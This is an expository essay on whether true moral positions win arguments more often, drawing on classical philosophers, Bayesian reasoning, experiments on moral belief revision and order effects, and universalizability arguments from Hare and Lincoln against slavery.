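# Whether true moral positions carry structural advantages in argument

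## What an advantage for moral truth would be

Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether moral argument favours the truth. On one view, someone who defends a true moral claim has an easier job than someone who defends a false one, whoever they are, because of how argument works. Plato attributed the idea to Socrates, Aristotle included it in his treatise on public speaking, and Milton used it to argue against the censorship of books. If this view is right, the result of a fair debate is evidence about the moral question, rather than only about the debaters and their audience.

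A position has a *truth advantage* if being true makes it more likely to win an argument when both sides are equal in skill and effort. The advantage is *structural* if it comes from the logic of the positions and the rules of argument, rather than from the speaker's talent, the audience's sympathies or luck. A position that wins 55 out of 100 debates against equally able opponents has an advantage, even though it loses the other 45. If a true view wins only because it flatters its audience, those wins are not evidence of a truth advantage. "Winning" can mean that the opponent gives in or that listeners side with the position, and either can happen without the other.

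A *position* is a set of moral and factual claims that one side of a debate accepts. For example, someone who thinks people in rich countries ought to give to the distant poor might hold that it is wrong to let a child drown in a pond to save the $5 it would cost to clean one's shoes, that physical distance is not directly relevant to morality, and that a $5 donation would save a child on the other side of the world. The first claim is a judgment about a case. The second is a *principle*, a general claim about what matters morally, and the third is a factual claim that somebody could check. Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics* uses these examples, which go back to the philosopher Peter Singer, to illustrate *moral intuitions*, which are judgments about a case or principle that seem right to a person without being inferred from anything else. On the account Bedke describes, an intuition resembles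 the way a stick in water looks bent. It can be mistaken, and a person can have it without believing it, so someone may lose an argument and change their mind while the old view still seems right to them.

### Four classic statements

Three other claims are easy to confuse with a truth advantage: that true moral views become popular, that good people argue well, and that the side that is right wins disputes about facts. Any of these could hold even if defending a true moral position didn't help a debater.

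In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates tells Polus that a wrongdoer who escapes punishment is more wretched than one who is punished. Polus remarks sarcastically that this will be even harder to refute than Socrates' previous claim. Socrates replies that it is impossible, "for the truth is never refuted". Polus then describes the tortures of a failed usurper, laughs, and invites Socrates to ask anyone present. Socrates accepts none of this as refutation. He says that false witnesses can crush a man by their number and reputation, and that the only witness he wants is Polus himself, whose agreement he sets out to win by questioning. His claim is therefore not about popularity. *Moral realism* (Dancy, 2011) makes the same distinction, arguing that people cannot make actions right by agreeing that they are right, any more than they can make bombs safe by agreeing that they are safe.

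On the safe reading of Socrates' remark about refutation, refuting a claim means showing that it is false. No truth can then be refuted, in ethics or any other subject, but nothing follows about who wins debates. On the bold reading, refuting a claim means leaving its defender in contradiction or without an answer, and Socrates is predicting that this never happens to someone defending a truth. Only the bold reading gives truth an advantage in argument, and that advantage is extreme.

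Aristotle's *Rhetoric* makes the milder claim that true and just things naturally tend to prevail over their opposites, so speakers have themselves to blame when judges decide wrongly. Aristotle grants that a trained speaker can argue either side of a question, but he holds that the facts do not support both sides equally well, and that what is true and better is "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in". This is close to a structural advantage, because he attributes the difference to the subject matter and not to the speaker. Blaming the speakers makes the claim hard to test, though, because anyone who counts each defeat of the just side as bad advocacy will never find a counterexample. This is one reason to define the advantage as a better chance of winning when the speakers are equally skilled.

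In the same treatise, Aristotle says that a speaker's character may be almost the most effective means of persuasion, and that listeners believe good men more readily than others, above all where certainty is impossible and opinions divide. Moral debate fits that description well. But trust in good speakers helps true positions only so far as good speakers hold them, and it would help a false position just as much if a good person defended it. Listeners can also infer expertise from how well someone argues. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, includes the arguments that rival experts offer among the evidence a novice can use to choose whom to trust. That inference is about the person, whereas a truth advantage would support a conclusion about the position, even if a stranger read the speech aloud.

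Milton's *Areopagitica* appeared in 1644 as an appeal to Parliament against a law on the licensing of printing that it had passed the year before (Solomon, *History Speaks*). "Let her and Falsehood grapple", Milton writes of Truth, and then asks who ever knew her to lose when the encounter was free and open. He also warns, in a passage people quote much less often, that prejudice and custom dim our eyes, so that truth can at first look less plausible than many errors. An audience that votes after an hour might therefore choose the error, and the advantage, if there is one, would show only over a longer exchange.

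Milton refused toleration to Catholicism and to anything "impious or evil absolutely" against faith or manners, by which he meant morals. So he wanted the law, rather than argument, to defeat the moral views he thought plainly wicked. Cambridge University Library describes the freedoms he argued for as partial and restricted.

John Stuart Mill raised the best-known doubt two centuries later. In chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), he rejects the view, which he attributes to Dr. Johnson, that truth always survives persecution. He calls it one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat until they become commonplaces. He says the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities suppressed it each time. He argues that people are often as zealous for error as for truth, and that enough legal or social punishment will usually stop either from spreading. For Mill,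 the real advantage of a true opinion is that people will generally keep rediscovering it until it reappears at a time when it can spread.

Mill denies here that truth beats force, but he does not deny that it beats error in argument. In the same chapter he writes that wrong opinions "gradually yield to fact and argument" once someone presents the facts and arguments to people. True views could therefore have an advantage in argument even if some stayed unpopular for centuries. Rediscovery is a weaker advantage. It favours truth only if people rediscover truths more often than they reinvent errors, which Mill takes for granted.

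*On Liberty* also shows why success in factual disputes would not establish that true moral positions have an advantage. In mathematics, Mill says, all the argument is on one side. In natural science, some rival explanation is always possible, and its opponents have to show why it fails. In morals, religion and politics, three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of dispelling the appearances that favour a different one. Two people can settle a disagreement about the height of a tower by measuring it, but they may agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about whether it is wrong to kill one person to save five.

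### What "true" means

All four writers assume that there is a moral truth to defend, which is roughly what philosophers call *moral realism*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), realists agree that moral statements purport to report facts and that at least some of them get the facts right. Many realists add that the facts do not depend on what anyone thinks. For a realist, "the true side tends to win" means the same thing in a moral dispute as in a dispute about the age of a fossil.

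The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* sorts the ways to disagree with moral realism into three. *Noncognitivists* hold that moral judgments do not aim at truth. According to A. J. Ayer, for example, a person who calls stealing money wrong is in effect saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. *Error theorists* think that moral judgments aim at truth but are never true, much as an atheist thinks of statements about what God wants. *Non-objectivists* accept moral facts but think that they depend on us, as a diamond's price does but its chemical composition does not.

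According to error theory, there are no moral truths, so true moral positions cannot have an advantage in argument. Noncognitivists can still speak of moral truth if they accept a *minimalist* account, on which "it is true that cruelty is wrong" only repeats that cruelty is wrong. "True moral positions tend to win" then means something like "cruelty is wrong, and people who argue against cruelty tend to win," along with similar claims about other moral questions. That could be so, and human attitudes would have to explain it. Some non-objectivists hold that moral truth consists in what people would accept after full reflection, so on their view truth is linked to success in good argument almost by definition.

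The word "because" in the definition raises a separate problem for realists. J. L. Mackie and Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that moral facts play no part in explaining what people believe, because our upbringing and culture would give us the same moral beliefs whatever the moral facts were. If so, it is hard to see how those facts could explain who wins a debate. A structural advantage partly avoids this problem, because it depends on logic and does not require moral facts to cause anyone's beliefs. True claims are all consistent with one another, so a person who accepts only true claims can never be caught in a contradiction. It does not follow that people with false views are much easier to catch.

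### What a win would be worth

Suppose that exactly one of two opposed positions, A and B, is true, and that the true one wins a debate with probability *q*, whichever it is. Before the debate an observer gives A a probability *p* of being true. A can win in two ways. It may be true and win, which has probability *pq*, or it may be false and win anyway, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). After a win for A, Bayes' theorem sets its new probability to the share that the first way has in the total:

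*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

With *p* = 0.20 and *q* = 0.6, the probability after one win is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32), or about 0.27, so a single win raises a sceptic's confidence a little. If *q* is 0.5, a win doesn't change anyone's confidence.

Repeated wins are stronger evidence. Each win multiplies the odds on A by *q*/(1 − *q*), here 1.5, so five independent wins raise odds of 1 to 4 to about 1.9 to 1, a probability of about 0.65. Each defeat cancels a win, so three wins and two defeats leave the observer at a probability of 0.27, the same as after a single win. A modest advantage is therefore informative mainly over many arguments, and it matters whether their outcomes are independent.

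Two debates are independent in the relevant sense if, once we know which position is true, knowing the result of one doesn't help us predict the result of the other. Debates before similar audiences are not independent, because the listeners share a culture and therefore many intuitions, and the speakers reuse arguments that earlier audiences liked. If students at one university like the case for A for reasons unrelated to whether A is true, next year's students probably will too.

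Even a small chance that the debates share a common cause greatly weakens the evidence from a run of wins. Suppose there is one chance in ten that something common to the audiences settles all five debates together, so that they amount to a single debate, which the true side wins with probability 0.6 as before. Otherwise the debates are independent. Five straight wins now raise the probability of A from 0.20 to only about 0.40. Twenty straight wins would raise it to only about 0.27, less than five wins do, because a run that long is almost certainly due to the common cause, so the observer has in effect seen one debate.

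In the eighteenth century Condorcet proved that if voters judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, then larger majorities are more reliable and very large ones are almost certain to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* treats both conclusions as controversial. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) say that real voters notoriously violate the independence condition, and prove a theorem on weaker assumptions in which large crowds do better than small groups but remain fallible. Their *Independent opinions?* (2013) traces independence to the causal network through which people interact and form their opinions, including the evidence they share. Similarly, a position that wins debates before five very different audiences has better support than one that wins five times before the same audience.

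The calculation also assumes that exactly one side is right. Mill thought it was more common for conflicting doctrines to "share the truth between them". An observer can make the assumption hold by comparing a position with its denial, but a position consists of several claims and is false if any one of them is false. A debate about giving to the distant poor may depend entirely on what $5 buys, in which case the result is little evidence for or against the moral principle.

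The harder problem is measuring *q* itself. A researcher can run debates on factual questions with known answers and count how often the right side wins, but doing the same for moral questions requires first deciding which side is right. A sample of old controversies that now look settled will overstate how often the right side wins if people agree about them today partly because one side won the argument.

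The other route is to look for reasons, in the way argument works, to expect *q* to be above 0.5. Philosophers' discussions of moral argument suggest four:

- Consistency across cases: a person with a false position may have to judge two cases differently while seeing no morally relevant difference between them.
- Universalizability: whoever makes a moral judgment about one case must make it about every case alike in the relevant respects, whoever occupies which role, and defenders of false positions may balk when the roles change.
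- Fewer *ad hoc* premises: a false position may need more claims that its defenders add only to save it from an objection, with no independent support.
- Robustness under cross-examination: a true position may hold up better against questions and arguments that nobody has yet raised.

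## Consistency across cases

If a parent lets one child stay up late and sends the other to bed, the second child will usually object, and the parent then has to name a difference between the children or change one of the rulings. Moral philosophers often argue in the same way. Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar use the term *consistency reasoning* for showing someone that they judge two cases differently although they see no morally relevant difference between them. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) reject the evidence for Campbell and Kumar's theory but call it the most extensively developed account of how moral reasoning might improve a society's beliefs.

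Campbell illustrates the appeal to consistency with a story from Nazi-occupied Norway. Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter on the run, collapsed snow-blind at a family's door. The mother admired him, but she expected the Nazis to murder her family if they discovered the rescue, and she said it would be madness not to hand him over. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he himself were in Jan's position. The thought of anyone surrendering Marius repelled her. The family could see no morally relevant difference between the two cases, so they felt bound to help Jan.

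### The pond and the famine

Singer compares a drowning child with a distant famine. In the first case, you pass a child drowning in a pond on your way to give a lecture, and wading in will muddy your clothes and may make you miss the lecture. Almost everyone judges that you must wade in. Many of the same people judge that you may spend spare money on luxuries, even though the money could feed a starving child abroad.

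On Campbell and Kumar's account, both verdicts arrive quickly, as intuitions. The person then thinks more slowly and notices that in both cases a child will die unless someone makes a small sacrifice. They look for a difference that would justify the two verdicts. Distance is an obvious candidate, so they test it against intuition by asking whether it would be all right to let a child drown because the pond was far away. If distance doesn't seem to matter in itself, they have nothing to justify the opposite verdicts, which most people find uncomfortable. Someone who keeps both verdicts anyway gives up, in Campbell and Kumar's words, "any semblance of having a good reason" for either one.

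The person can now revise the less tenable verdict, which Singer expects to be the one about the famine. Or they can propose another difference, which is then tested with a new pair of cases. They might say that nobody else can save the child in the pond, whereas thousands of people could give to famine relief. Singer replies by putting other people around the pond, all of them doing nothing. If you must still wade in, the number of possible rescuers doesn't justify judging the two cases differently.

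Unger's *Living High and Letting Die* (1996) examines more than a dozen possible moral differences between saving a child from drowning in a pond and giving to distant aid, among them social distance, the role of governments, and the contrast between an emergency and a chronic horror. Singer's argument that the two cases are alike may not survive every one of them. To test the last, imagine that a different child falls into the pond every morning. Someone who thinks you may sometimes walk on and give your lecture has found a difference they accept, so the original comparison no longer pushes them to treat the two cases alike.

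### Why contradictions might favour the truth

Two opposite verdicts about two different cases do not contradict each other by themselves. The contradiction appears only when we write down everything the person accepts:

1. It is wrong to leave the child in the pond.
2. It is not wrong to keep the money that would save a distant child.
3. There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.
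4. Cases with no morally relevant difference between them deserve the same verdict.

Any three of these four claims imply that the fourth is false. Claim 3 is a *bridging premise*, a claim that links an agreed judgment to a disputed one. Singer's argument depends on it as much as on the pond case.

The basic case for thinking that consistency reasoning favours truth is that a false belief may conflict with true beliefs the same person holds, and an opponent can point out the conflict. An opponent could not find a contradiction among beliefs that are all true, because true beliefs cannot contradict one another.

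Everyone has some false beliefs, though, and the more of them a person has, the less protection they get from being right about the question under debate. Suppose an opponent attacks a claim with a valid argument from two of its defender's other beliefs, each of which independently has a 0.9 chance of being true. Both beliefs will be true in 81% of the possible pairs. If the claim is true, none of those pairs can refute it, since a valid argument with true premises can't have a false conclusion, so the opponent has to find a refutation among the other 19%. The opponent can search all the pairs if the claim is false.

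This apparent advantage shrinks quickly when arguments use more beliefs or when fewer of the defender's beliefs are true. An argument from four beliefs leaves 34% of the combinations open to someone attacking a true claim. If only half of the defender's beliefs are true, 75% of the pairs are open. These figures measure only which combinations could contain a refutation, not how many do. A false claim is quite safe from refutation if it conflicts with little else a person believes, and whole systems of false moral claims can be consistent.

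Exposing a contradiction also doesn't show which belief to give up. If one belief is true and the other false, a person who gives up the one they are less sure of moves towards the truth only if they were surer of the true one. Consistency reasoning therefore works well for people who are already surer of their true moral beliefs than of their false ones. If someone's most confident moral beliefs are prejudices, it will tend to bring their better judgments into line with those prejudices.

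### Running the same cases backwards

The main difficulty is that a contradiction does not show which belief to drop. Marius's mother could have answered that the Oslo family would have to hand Marius over too, much as she loved him. She would have been just as consistent, but Jan would have gone to the Nazis.

Singer's pond argument has the same problem. He keeps claims 1, 3 and 4 and concludes that claim 2 is false, so we must give. Somebody else can keep claims 2, 3 and 4 and conclude that it is not wrong to leave the child in the pond. Unger calls this view Negativism and finds it "repellently implausible", as nearly everyone would. But rejecting it as implausible relies on an intuition about the pond, because the demand for consistency does not favor either conclusion.

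A third person keeps both verdicts and denies claim 3. This response is much more popular, and Unger thinks it has produced a stand-off lasting many years. He compares the pond with a case he calls the Envelope. UNICEF writes to ask you for $100, you correctly believe that over thirty more children will die soon if you don't send it, and you throw the letter away. Almost everyone's reaction is that you have done nothing wrong. Many philosophers infer that there must be a big moral difference between the cases, even if it is hard to state, and that we have a duty to rescue certain people but no general duty to aid everyone in great need. They therefore take the Envelope as evidence against the general principle that Singer uses the pond to support.

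Unger calls these philosophers *Preservationists* because they try to preserve nearly all our reactions to particular cases, and he counts Frances Kamm and Judith Thomson as close to the pure type. He is a *Liberationist*, who thinks many such reactions come from distorting habits of mind and do not reflect our basic moral values. If he could show that our leniency about the Envelope depends on something we consider irrelevant, such as how conspicuous the suffering is, that would be a reason to drop claim 2 in particular. A critic could use the same argument against claim 1, since the suffering of a child drowning in front of us is highly conspicuous. Unger also says that Liberationism's moral content makes its supporters suspicious of so many reactions, so someone who doesn't already share that content has less reason to be suspicious.

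Another possible tie-breaker is to trust general principles over reactions to cases. Nye, in *Directly Plausible Principles*, argues that moral reasoning should be founded on the plausibility of general ethical principles once we fully understand them. If "distance makes no moral difference" is plausible in its own right, a person could keep it even when their reaction to a particular case conflicts with it. Kamm advises nearly the opposite. She tells philosophers not to treat a judgment about a case as an error just because it conflicts with a simple or intuitively plausible principle, and to look for a different principle that fits all their judgments. Both rules would settle many conflicts, but some in opposite ways, so an argument from consistency also needs an argument for which rule to follow.

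Consistency reasoning is still useful, because a person can learn from it that at least one of their beliefs is false. Each way of resolving the contradiction also brings difficulties. Denying claim 3, for example, commits them to finding a difference that holds up in further cases. These difficulties would favour truth if they were usually greater for false positions, but the logic of contradiction alone does not guarantee that.

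### What people do with a counterexample

Psychologists have tested whether people revise any of their moral beliefs when those beliefs conflict. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, used a principle that most people strongly endorse in the abstract: in life-or-death situations, always do whatever is necessary to save the most lives. They paired it with the Transplant dilemma, in which a surgeon could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Almost everyone rejects the killing, although it would save the most lives.

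In the first experiment, 195 people recruited online judged six short stories in one morning session. One group read the Transplant dilemma last, while a control group never saw it. Everyone then rated their agreement with the principle on an unnumbered slider, and the computer converted its position to a score from 0 to 100. The slider and a set of unrelated statements made it hard for people to guess the purpose of the study or remember their answers. About six hours later, 67 participants came back, judged four other stories and rated the principle again.

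People who had read the Transplant dilemma agreed less with the principle. The group averages differed by 0.79 standard deviations in the morning and 0.59 in the evening, which psychologists conventionally call medium to large. The researchers found no reliable change within the Transplant group over the day.

A second experiment started with 373 people, 117 of whom gave usable data in both sittings. A randomly chosen participant who hadn't read the dilemma would have rated the principle higher than a randomly chosen one who had about 82% of the time in the morning and 80% in the evening, where 50% would mean no effect. The figure was 67% for participants who rated the principle only in the evening, and so hadn't been prompted to reconsider it just after reading the dilemma. Horne and colleagues take this to mean that people revise such beliefs spontaneously. They suggest that people find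 a conflict among their own beliefs harder to dismiss than contrary evidence from outside, which they tend to reject or reinterpret.

Around two-thirds of the participants in each experiment did not return, although their morning ratings did not differ reliably from those of the participants who did. Nobody rated the principle before reading the stories, so the revision is inferred from the difference between groups. Horne and colleagues also grant that some participants may not have had killing in mind when they first read "whatever means necessary". The dilemma may have shown those participants what the principle implied, in which case they clarified a belief more than they abandoned one.

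The order of the tasks matters most for the question of truth. Participants judged the surgeon first and the principle afterwards, and they never judged the surgeon again. The experiments could therefore detect people giving up the principle to keep their verdict, but not the reverse. A utilitarian who thinks the surgeon should operate will say the dilemma moved people away from the truth. The results are good evidence that a counterexample can change people's minds for at least several hours, but they don't show whether it brings them closer to the truth.

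### The order of the cases

Researchers can see the two-directions problem in people's answers when they vary which case comes first. They usually use two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a person into the boxcar's path.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave such pairs to professional philosophers, academics in other fields, and people outside universities. Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. Those who read Push first rated flipping the switch about half a point worse, on average, than those who read Switch first. Among the philosophers, 73% rated the two actions the same when Push came first, compared with 54% when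 Switch came first. The order effect was about the same size in all three groups.

*The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) describes how people who start with Push tend to condemn pushing and then condemn flipping the switch as well. People who start with Switch tend to approve of flipping the switch but still don't approve of pushing. The groups differ only in the order in which they read the cases, but in terms of consistency reasoning, the first group revises a verdict and the second claims a relevant difference between the cases.

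Philosophers can defend that difference with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a merely foreseen side effect. Pushing uses the victim's body to stop the boxcar, whereas the person on the side track dies as a side effect. At the end of the questionnaire, 62% of the philosophers who had read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. When two pairs of cases both came in the order that encouraged unequal verdicts, 70% endorsed it, and when both came in the opposite order, 28% did. Schwitzgebel interprets these results to mean that the order influenced some philosophers' verdicts, and that they then chose a principle to fit.

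The effect on principles has not held up well, but the effect on verdicts has. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, repeated the test with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 59% endorsed double effect after reading Switch first and 62% after reading the other case first, a difference well within chance and opposite to the predicted direction. Across the whole sample, however, the average rating of Switch rose from 3.2 when people read it first to 4.2 when they read it second. Since 4 meant "neither good nor bad", the average went from mildly good to slightly bad. The rating of Push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*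 lists several earlier studies in which people also rated flipping the switch as less permissible after reading Push.

The follow-up tested whether reflection or expertise would reduce the order effect. Half the participants were told to think of arguments on both sides and of other versions of the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Some reported that they knew the trolley problem well, that they were experts on it, or that they already had a stable opinion about it. None of these factors detectably reduced the effect. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave the two trolley cases the same rating when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The figures for other philosophers were 42% and 52%, though the difference between the two groups could be chance. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they were surprised, and they still doubt that Judith Thomson,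 who wrote some of the classic papers on the problem, would change her verdicts depending on the order.

Reflection did make participants less likely to give the cases the same rating. Across both orders, 39% of those who had to reflect did so, compared with 54% of those who answered at their own pace. More thought seems to have helped people find differences between the cases, or become more confident in the ones they already saw. If so, consistency reasoning may be less likely to move careful opponents than careless ones, whichever side is right.

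Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested a kind of inconsistency that is harder to excuse. Participants chose between a safe programme and a risky one in a disaster that threatened hundreds of lives. Some read how many people would "be saved" under each programme, and others read how many would "die", with the same underlying numbers. Among philosophers, 32% chose the risky programme in the first version and 79% in the second. There was no moral difference between the versions, unless people read "200 people will be saved" as at least 200, as one psychologist has proposed. When participants then considered a similar disaster with the opposite wording, their choices were closer to an even split, as one would expect if some noticed the parallel and tried to answer consistently.

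In the 2015 study, the share of people who rated Push and Switch alike rose from 24% to 45% when Push came first. A shift among about a fifth of the participants would be enough to produce that, so the order effect doesn't mean that everyone's views are unstable. But a fifth of the audience can decide a close debate. Opening with Push makes it easier to argue that both acts are wrong, and opening with Switch makes it easier to argue that they differ. Choosing the first case therefore gives whoever speaks first an advantage, whether or not they are right.

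### Doubts about the evidence

Kumar and Campbell read these order effects as support for their theory. On their account, people who have just condemned pushing see no relevant difference when they consider flipping the switch, so they condemn that too. In *A Better Ape* (2022), they say there is plenty of evidence that consistency reasoning changes people's moral opinions. Rehren and Blunden searched all of Kumar and Campbell's publications on the subject and found that they cite three papers for this claim, all on order effects.

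None of the three papers was meant to measure consistency reasoning, and psychologists have other explanations for the results. Zachary Horne and two colleagues argued in 2013 that people treat the first dilemma as new evidence and update their beliefs, more in one direction than in the other. Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann proposed in 2014 that the first dilemma draws attention to one part of the causal story, and that people carry this focus over to the second. After reading about someone who pushes a man to his death, a reader may see the switch mainly as a device that kills the person on the side track. On that account, the reader never compares the two verdicts or looks for a relevant difference, and so doesn't reason from consistency. The order effects don't show which explanation is right.

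The effects also look small beside the changes that Kumar and Campbell want to explain, such as people coming to believe that slavery is unjust after thinking it just. Rehren and Blunden point out that half a point is less than a tenth of the scale. This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because an average doesn't show how the change is distributed. If one person in ten moved five points, reversing their view, and nobody else moved, the average would still shift by only half a point. The full-point shift in the later study is also harder to dismiss. But all these results come from dilemmas about killing some people to save others, and as Rehren and Blunden argue, they may not carry over to questions about equality or the treatment of outsiders.

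Small changes could still add up. If each episode of consistency reasoning moved someone by half a point and the effect lasted, six episodes would take them from 5.5 to 2.5, from thinking an act bad to thinking it good. Rehren and Blunden say this requires that people reason in this way fairly often and that the changes persist, and they know of no research that establishes either. Horne and colleagues' experiments, which Rehren and Blunden do not cite, provide a little of the missing evidence, since the effect there was larger and lasted about six hours. But those experiments set a case against a principle instead of another case, and six hours is a short time for a change in moral belief to last. The changes must also be in the same direction. With most pairs of cases, people can revise their judgment of either one to match the other, so a second episode might undo the first.

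Rehren and Blunden say that nobody knows whether consistency reasoning is powerless, and that researchers should study it directly and in everyday life. They raise separate doubts about its role in historical changes such as the abolition of slavery.

*Why Bother with Political Arguments?* (Kumar and May 2023) defends moral argument with a different kind of evidence. Students in a college ethics class who studied an argument for vegetarianism later bought less meat in the dining hall than classmates assigned an argument for giving to charity. In other experiments, people gave more of a bonus to charity after reading moral arguments, provided the arguments were engaging. These results concern real purchases and donations, so they avoid the worry about trolley problems. They show that arguments can change behaviour but don't isolate consistency reasoning as the cause. Rehren and Blunden cite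 later work, which May co-wrote, as some evidence that when moral arguments persuade people, it is not mainly by getting them to reason.

Kumar and May also give the example of the many people who disapproved of homosexuality, discovered that someone they love is gay, and reasoned that if this person doesn't deserve stigma, other gay people don't either. But a father who learns that his son is gay could instead conclude that if he condemns gay strangers, he must condemn his son. Kumar and May think that love and respect remove barriers to seeing the oppression that gay people suffer. If they are right, the father's affection for his son, more than the demand for consistency, makes him give up the false belief and keep the true one.

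## Universalizability: applying one's own principle to everyone

When Marius asked his mother to imagine her own son as the fugitive, he gave her the same case with different people in it. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002) thought such comparisons unusually hard to evade. He relied on universalizability, the requirement to judge like cases alike even when the roles change. If Hare was right, people will struggle to defend a moral position that favours themselves, because they would have to accept the same treatment from others.

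### Hare's creditor

Hare presented the argument in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* retells. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. B is thinking of imprisoning A.

1. B says, "I ought to put A into prison."
2. Since "ought" judgments are universalizable, B must accept a principle that names nobody, such as "If this is the only way to recover the debt, the creditor should imprison the debtor."
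3. That principle also covers B's own debt, so C should imprison B.
4. Moral judgments are *prescriptive*, which means that to accept one sincerely is to want people to act on it. B would have to want C to imprison him.
5. B wants nothing of the kind, so he can't sincerely accept the principle, and he must withdraw his judgment.

The argument works without C. Even if B owes nothing, his principle implies that he should go to prison if he is ever in A's situation, and Hare doubts that B could honestly accept that either.

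Singer's opponents can look for a relevant difference between the pond and the famine. B can't do this as easily, because the two cases differ only in who is the creditor and who is the debtor. Hare treats the ban on appealing to such differences as a fact about language. In a reply to J. L. Mackie in *Utility and Rights* (Frey 1984), he imagines someone who agrees that another man is in exactly the same situation, including his psychology, but still says that the other man ought to do something and he himself ought not. Hare thinks this person breaks the rules for using "ought", much as someone breaks the rules for "all" by saying that all the books on a shelf are blue except one.

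Step 4 is easier to doubt. People often say they ought to do something they have no intention of doing. A thief may think the court ought to jail him and still hope it won't. If B can likewise believe C ought to imprison him while dreading it, his dread is no reason to withdraw anything.

B can also stop using the word "ought". If he just says "I will put A into prison", Hare's argument doesn't apply to him. Hare calls a person who consistently does this an *amoralist*. B then gives up the moral debate, since he no longer claims to be in the right, but he can still imprison A. Hare adds that amoralism is usually imprudent. He argues that even parents who cared only about their child's interests would teach the child moral habits, because the easiest way to seem upright is to be upright. Mackie answers that parents in a slave-owning aristocracy would do better to raise a well-behaved slave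 owner. According to Hare, if reform is a real possibility, the society is probably unstable, and its privileged members would be wise to work for a more equal one. This argument gives slave owners no selfish reason to change where slavery is secure.

### Kant and Habermas

Immanuel Kant had proposed a different test in the eighteenth century. He asked whether a person's *maxim*, the rule they act on, could become a law for everyone. Suppose someone gets a loan by promising to repay it, with no intention of doing so. If everyone short of money did this, nobody would believe such promises and nobody would lend, so the plan works only as long as most people don't follow it. B's plan doesn't have this problem, because every creditor could jail every debtor without making it impossible for the others to do the same. Kant also asked whether a person could consistently *will* a world run on their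 maxim. This is closer to Hare's question, but Hare's argument depends on what B would want in the debtor's place.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that anyone who seriously tries to convince others by giving reasons already assumes that everyone affected may speak and object on equal terms, and that only the better argument should decide. If so, a person who argues that some people deserve no hearing would be contradicting an assumption they make by arguing. This would give egalitarians an advantage in every debate, whatever the other side said.

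The weakness is that speakers can treat only the people they are arguing with as equals. George Fitzhugh, a Virginian who argued that slavery was good for slaves, describes in *Cannibals All! or, Slaves Without Masters* (1857) how he met distinguished abolitionists, read their books and corresponded with them. He could give white abolitionists a fair hearing without consulting any enslaved people. Respecting someone's right to reply in a conversation also falls far short of granting them legal freedom.

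### Lincoln's note on slavery

Abraham Lincoln used role reversal against slavery in a one-page note, *Notes Regarding Slavery*. He almost certainly wrote it after May 1854, when the Kansas-Nebraska Act reopened the national argument over slavery. Lincoln supposes that A has proved that he may rightfully enslave B, and asks why B may not "snatch the same argument" and prove that he may enslave A.

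A first appeals to colour, because he is white and B is black. Lincoln replies that if lighter people may enslave darker ones, A must be a slave to the first man he meets with fairer skin than his own. A then says he meant that whites are intellectually superior to blacks. Lincoln answers that by this rule A must be a slave to the first man he meets who is cleverer than he is. Finally, A says that a man may enslave another if he can make it his interest to do so. Lincoln replies that B may then enslave A on the same condition.

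Lincoln grants, for the sake of argument, the false claim that white people are more intelligent. He could have disputed it at length without persuading someone who would never give it up. Even if the claim were true, A's principle would allow anyone more intelligent than A to enslave him.

The colour and intellect rules backfire on A because they are comparative, and almost everybody has darker skin than someone and is less clever than someone. A could avoid this with a fixed rule, such as that it is right to enslave anyone with an African ancestor. If he has no such ancestor, the rule entitles nobody to enslave him. Lincoln's reversal then fails, but Hare's still works, because Hare can ask A whether he would accept slavery if he discovered he had an African great-grandmother.

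The interest rule is harder to refute, since A can accept the reversal. He would then have no moral complaint if B overpowered him, but he may be willing to take that risk if he has all the guns. Even if Lincoln's argument succeeded completely, it would remove only A's three reasons. It would not prove that slavery is wrong, because A might have a fourth reason.

### Fitzhugh's wider principle

Fitzhugh thought other Southerners made their case inconsistent by defending Black slavery as an exception. He said they admitted that slavery in general was wrong, then defended the exception by citing the Bible and the practice of most nations, both of which he took to approve of slavery in general. He instead defended slavery "in the abstract", for people of any colour. He wrote that if white slavery violated natural rights, the Bible could not be true.

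He had made a similar argument three years earlier in *Sociology for the South* (1854). The Encyclopedia.com entry on the book quotes his remark that some people "were born with saddles on their backs" and others booted and spurred to ride them.

Fitzhugh's general principle is roughly that people who can't look after themselves need masters. It mentions no race, but he applies it very unevenly. He says almost all Black people require masters, whereas among whites only the children, the women, the very weak, the poor, the ignorant and others like them need "some protective and governing relation of this kind". He adds that personal liberty will remain a blessing for all whites until America runs out of free land, which might take centuries. According to Documenting the American South, he held in the 1854 book that whites were innately superior in morality and intellect. He avoided one inconsistency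 by widening his principle to cover some whites, though not himself, and then relied on false claims about Black people to keep the practice much as it was.

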